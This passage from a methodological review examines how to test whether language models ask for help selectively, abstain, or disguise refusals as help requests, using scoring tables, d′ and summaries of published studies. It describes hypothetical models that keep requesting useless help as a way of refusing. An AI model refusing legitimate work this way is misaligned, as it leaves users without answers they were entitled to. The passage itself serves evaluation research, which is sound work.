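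The last class can be large even when retrieval barely changes overall accuracy. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 47.4% of questions right from memory and 49.1% right when it answered from retrieved documents. A program trained to choose between the two answers for each question got 57.1% right, so at least one of the two answers was right for at least that share of questions. Retrieval therefore turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 9.7% of questions, and a right answer into a wrong one on at least 8.0%. Luck probably doesn't explain much of this, since a program can't learn to predict it.

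With only one run of each kind, though, luck affects the sorting. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, with or without help. About 25 questions will land in each class, so 25 will look as if only help could solve them, although help adds nothing. An equally large number of spoiled questions is a sign of this problem. It is better to run each question perhaps ten times in each condition and use the two success rates. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, asking is then the best action on any question where help raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points and brings it above 60%.

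The free trials come last, again in new conversations. The experimenter tells the model the scoring rules, the penalty for asking and the helper's record, and the model chooses whether to answer, ask or abstain. The experimenter then reports how often the model asked and how often it abstained in each class.

### Two models with the same number of right answers

Suppose a test has 100 questions. Two models, R and H, can each solve 50 of them alone, another 30 only with help, and the remaining 20 not even with help. Help never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Model R asks for help on all 50 questions that it can't solve alone, and gives a wrong answer when the help fails. Model H asks for help on the 30 that it can solve only with help, and abstains on the other 20.

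| Class | Questions | R asks | R's score | H asks | H abstains | H's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Solved only with help | 30 | 30 | 24 | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Solved neither way | 20 | 20 | −24 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 74 |

Many ordinary measures can't distinguish these models. Both get 80 answers right, including all of the same 50 questions that they answer without help. If the experimenter removed the helper and counted every request as an abstention, both would abstain on the same 50 questions. The 24-point difference comes entirely from the 20 questions on which R loses points for requesting help that doesn't work and then answers anyway.

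That difference depends on what the test allows after a failed request. If R could abstain once it saw that the help was useless, it would lose 0.2 points instead of 1.2 on each of those questions, and its total would be 70. When Pagadala and colleagues supplied uninformative documents, Gemma abstained in 57.8% of its responses, while Nemotron abstained in only 0.6% and almost always committed to an answer. A model like Nemotron therefore loses much more by asking indiscriminately than one like Gemma. The experimenter should decide in advance whether a model may abstain after taking help, and count "asked, then abstained" as a separate outcome.

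### Changing the helper, the price and the options

R's results show that it doesn't ask for help selectively, but they don't show why. R might use "ask" as a substitute for refusing, or it might use "ask" to get help but be unable to predict which questions the helper will fail on. Three changes to the test help distinguish these explanations.

The first is to make the helper useless and either tell the model so or show it a record of the helper's failures, because a model that doesn't know about the change has no reason to behave differently. The useless help should look like useful help. Pagadala and colleagues took the top search results, left out the known evidence documents and any text containing the right answer, and kept the length of the rest within 10% of that of the useful documents.

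The second is to deduct more points for each help request. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining carries no penalty, so even help that always works is worth at most 1 point. If each request loses 1.2 points, asking always scores worse than abstaining.

The third is to run the test with only two options, answering and asking, and then run it again with an option to abstain that carries the same penalty as asking. Otherwise, a model might switch from asking to abstaining just to avoid the penalty.

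| Change | Help-seeker | Disguised refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Useless helper, price 0.2 | Stops asking and abstains on 50, scoring 50 | Still asks on 50, scoring −10 |
| Working helper, price 1.2 | Stops asking and abstains on 50, scoring 50 | Still asks on 50, scoring 0 |
| Option to abstain added, both at 0.2 | Asks on the same 30 as before | Moves some or all of its requests to the new option |

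In the two-option version, a help-seeker like H would guess on the 20 hopeless questions, because a wrong guess loses 1 point and a failed request loses 1.2. If it could also abstain, it would abstain on those questions, but it would have no reason to change its help requests on the other questions.

A model that uses "ask" to refuse could still pass the third test if it strongly prefers that word and never chooses the new option. Model R could already abstain without penalty and didn't. Making the helper useless reveals more about such a model, because a refuser would keep asking after learning that the helper never works, whereas a model that sincerely seeks help, even indiscriminately, would stop.

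A model's response to the price is harder to interpret. A model that keeps asking at a price of 1.2 may be bad at the arithmetic, as the models in You and colleagues' study often were. If it also keeps asking a helper it knows is useless, refusal becomes the more likely explanation.

### Other reasons for pressing "ask"

A model may prefer a particular label or position regardless of what the option does. If asking is option 5 and abstaining is option 6, the experimenter should swap the two on half of the questions. A model that chooses by meaning will ask equally often under both numberings. If a model picks "5" on 40% of questions under both, it is probably responding to the label or position, and the 40% doesn't measure how often it chooses to ask for help.

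Wording needs a similar check, because a single added instruction shifted abstention substantially in Moon's experiments. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, compares 16 paraphrased scenarios with the originals and counts the paraphrases on which a model's rate of acting changes by 60 percentage points or more. It also tests whether risky-sounding words drive the decision. The same kind of cue made some models more likely to act and others less likely, which suggests that the models don't all share one shortcut. An experimenter therefore can't correct for wording by applying the same adjustment to every model.

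Some refusals have nothing to do with knowledge. A model may know which medicines are dangerous to combine but decline to say because its developers trained it to be careful with medical questions. It declines even in the forced trials, where it has to answer, and often with help as well. These policy refusals belong in a separate class, because scoring them as wrong answers would group them with the questions the model can solve neither alone nor with help, and make it look as if the model had wisely abstained.

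Broken replies can also look like abstentions. Pagadala and colleagues first grouped abstentions and invalid responses under one label, then split them. When a Qwen model had no documents to read and the conversation repeated the model's earlier wrong answer, 16.4% of its responses fell under the combined label, but only 2.0% of all responses were abstentions. Another 11.0% were failures, such as running out of space before giving an answer, and the rest gave no single answer. Similarly, an agent that can't do a task may appear to be holding back. Liu and colleagues address this in their paired agent tasks by separately reporting restraint for only the pairs where the agent completed the version it was supposed to carry out.

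A reply can also decline and ask for help at the same time, as when the model trained by Liang and colleagues abstains and names the missing information. Such a reply counts as a help request if someone supplies that information and the model then answers. If the conversation ends there, it counts as an abstention with an explanation.

Finally, the experimenter should check that the model uses the help it gets, for example by giving it help meant for a different question. If its answers are just as accurate, the original help made no difference. In search tasks, Pagadala and colleagues found that putting the decisive page at the top of the results often failed because the agent never opened it. Placing the decisive passage directly in the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. Even then, Nemotron searched until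 it ran out of attempts and returned no answer in 19 of 51 episodes. A question can therefore count as "solved neither way" either because the helper lacks the answer or because the model doesn't use it, and these problems need different fixes.

### Hit rates and false alarms

A model that asks for help on most questions will ask on most of the ones where help works, so a high rate of asking on those questions is little evidence of good judgment. Signal detection theory was developed for problems like this, such as evaluating radar operators. It separates an operator's sensitivity, which is how well they tell aircraft from noise, from their response bias, which is how readily they report an aircraft.

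For help requests, the signal is a question that the model solves only with help. The hit rate is the share of these questions on which it asks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other questions on which it asks. The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ (read as "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 20% into −0.84. A model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of 1.68. A model that asks at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates and a d′ of 0, however often it asks.

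The three models below have almost the same sensitivity but differ in how readily they ask for help. For the earlier mix of 100 questions, the last two columns show how many points each model gains or loses by asking, compared with answering the 50 it can solve and abstaining on the rest. A given model is equally likely to ask on every question outside the "only with help" class, and it answers wrongly when help fails.

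| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Points from asking, price 0.2 | Points from asking, price 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 10.3 | 1.1 |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 12.4 | −6.6 |
| Eager | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | 5.8 | −26.0 |

At the lower penalty for asking, the moderate model does best, and at the higher penalty only the cautious model gains anything. The eager model only needs to ask less readily, but a developer might mistake its poor score for an inability to judge when help is useful. Testing one model at several penalties shows whether it can adjust how readily it asks. Both rates should fall as the penalty rises, while d′ stays about the same. If neither rate changes, the model isn't adjusting to the penalty.

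The comparison depends on which questions count as signals. If the experimenter instead decides that the model should ask for help on every question it gets wrong without help, model R has a perfect record, because it asks on all 50 such questions and no others. H has a hit rate of only 60%. Ackerman's correlation has the same weakness if abstentions don't count as delegation. With no surface cues to control for, it would be 1 for R and about 0.65 for H, so R would rank higher despite being the worse model.

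Pooling all the other questions can also hide the problem. R's false-alarm rate is 20 out of 70, or 29%. If the test had 65 questions that R could solve alone and only 5 that it couldn't solve even with help, the rate would drop to 7% with no change in R's behavior. The most useful way to separate asking from refusing is to leave out the questions a model solves alone and compare its request rate on questions it can solve only with help to its rate on questions it can't solve even with help. Both rates are 100% for R, while H's are 100% and 0%.

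A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite position on the bell curve, so researchers commonly add half a request to each count and one question to each total. With this adjustment, d′ between the two unsolved classes is about 4.1 for H and 0.2 for R. R's value is above zero only because the classes differ in size. Small classes also increase sampling error. With 30 questions in a class, a model with a true hit rate of 80% could easily show anything from 66% to 94%.

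In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues describe a more elaborate measure from the same theory, meta-d′, which captures how well confidence ratings separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers divide it by d′ for the task itself, so that skill at the task isn't counted as self-knowledge. But meta-d′ concerns only the model's own answers, so a model could have excellent meta-d′ and still behave exactly like R.

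### Studies that include all three actions

Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, trained a model to choose between answering, asking and abstaining. In the paper's opening example, someone who has been in their job for fourteen months asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. A system finds the correct rule, which requires two years of service, but says yes without finding out how long the person has worked there. Baidya's rule is to ask when the user could supply the missing information, and to abstain when no reply from the user would help. This is the same as the distinction between questions solved only with help and questions solved neither with help nor without it.

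The model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, trained on 9,000 examples and tested on 5,218. The table gives its F1 score for each action, which combines precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1. The last column shows the score a program would get by always choosing that action.

| Correct action | Share of test | Trained model's F1 | F1 from always choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 24.2% | 71.2% | 39.0% |
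| Ask | 38.8% | 32.6% | 55.9% |
| Abstain | 36.9% | 63.4% | 54.0% |

The model learned when to answer and, to some extent, when to abstain, but it did worse at asking than a program that always asks. Its most common mistake was to abstain when it should have asked, which it did in 15 of 30 cases. One of these was "Did she win any awards for that performance?", asked in the fifth turn of a conversation. The prompt's 512-token limit had cut off the turns that identified the woman and the performance. Accuracy was 78.4% on single questions and 25.6% on questions within a conversation, and Baidya attributes much of the gap to this limit.

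The labels may be another reason. Many of the "ask" examples come from QuAC, a set of conversations about Wikipedia articles. Baidya used QuAC's "follow up" mark as the sign that a model should ask, but QuAC's annotators used it for topics worth asking more about, so many of those questions probably already had a good answer.

Baidya reports a gain of 20.3 percentage points in average F1 over the best untrained system, but the two scores come from different test sets. According to the abstract, the trained model also cut hallucinations from 42.7% to 33.8%, but in the detailed results the 33.8% belongs to an untrained system. More importantly for measuring help, the scoring covers only which action the model chooses. Nobody answers the model's questions, so when asking is the right action, a pointless question scores as high as a useful one.

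Lin and colleagues' survey names *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) as a second study of this kind, but its models have only two actions and can't ask for anything. They were trained to read a set of documents and either answer with a quotation as evidence or state that the evidence is insufficient, in which case they may still offer a guess with a warning. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of correctly reporting insufficient evidence from 42.2% to 74.9%, but lowered its accuracy on questions with sufficient evidence from 78.8% to 74.3%.

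Zhao and colleagues clearly mistook help requests for refusals when they compared other systems in that study. They gave three search agents, including Search-R1, the documents and a single turn, and counted any attempt to search as abstaining. By this measure, Search-R1 correctly "abstained" on 47.6% of the HotpotQA questions whose documents lacked the evidence, compared with 66.2% for the trained Qwen model. But Search-R1 had learned to search until it could answer, and another search might have found the missing document, so its requests could have been sensible without being refusals. On questions whose documents did contain the evidence, the same rule counts a second search to confirm an answer as a wrongful refusal.

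Yang and Wu's medical test also has three actions, but handing the patient to a clinician is another way of getting help, so a model can't decline to answer without making one of two kinds of request. None of these studies penalizes asking for help or groups its test questions by what help would have achieved.

### What the published measures can separate

| Measure | What it separates | What it can't separate |
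|---|---|---|
| Abs(0) and Delta (Gul and colleagues) | Avoiding unknown questions from avoiding known ones | Asking from abstaining |
| Partial correlation (Ackerman) | Delegating likely errors from following the listed surface cues | Delegating from refusing |
| Regret (You and colleagues) | Good choices from costly ones at a stated price | A refusal from a miscalculation |
| Equal-score offers (You and colleagues) | Weighing the net value of help from reacting to one of its terms | Sound judgment from ignoring the terms altogether |
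| Ask-F1 (Trinh and colleagues) | Questions that fill a gap from questions that don't | Restraint from needless asking when nothing is missing |
| Paired accuracy (Liu and colleagues) | Holding back when necessary from always holding back | Asking from refusing |
| Fixed reward for stopping (*Knowing When to Quit*) | Finishing an answer from giving up on it | Deferring from refusing |
| F1 for three actions (Baidya) | Choosing to ask from choosing to abstain | Useful requests from useless ones |
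| Searches counted as abstentions (Zhao and colleagues) | Accepting the documents from finding them insufficient | Searching again from refusing |
| Supplied evidence (Pagadala and colleagues) | Help that never arrived from help that went unused | Choosing to ask from having help imposed |
| Forced and free trials, by class | Requests that help can satisfy from requests that it can't | Refusal from misplaced trust in the helper, unless the helper also changes |

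The full design takes many more runs than any single measure in the table. With ten forced runs of each kind, 100 questions need 2,000 answers before the free trials begin, and the three changes to the test add several hundred more. This is practical when the helper is a search tool or another model. Asking human experts for a new answer every time would be impractical, but the experimenter can collect one answer per question and reuse it, as HiL-Bench does with its stored replies. Reuse works only if the model's request doesn't affect the answer, so it suits experts who judge a fixed question better than colleagues who respond to the model's own wording.
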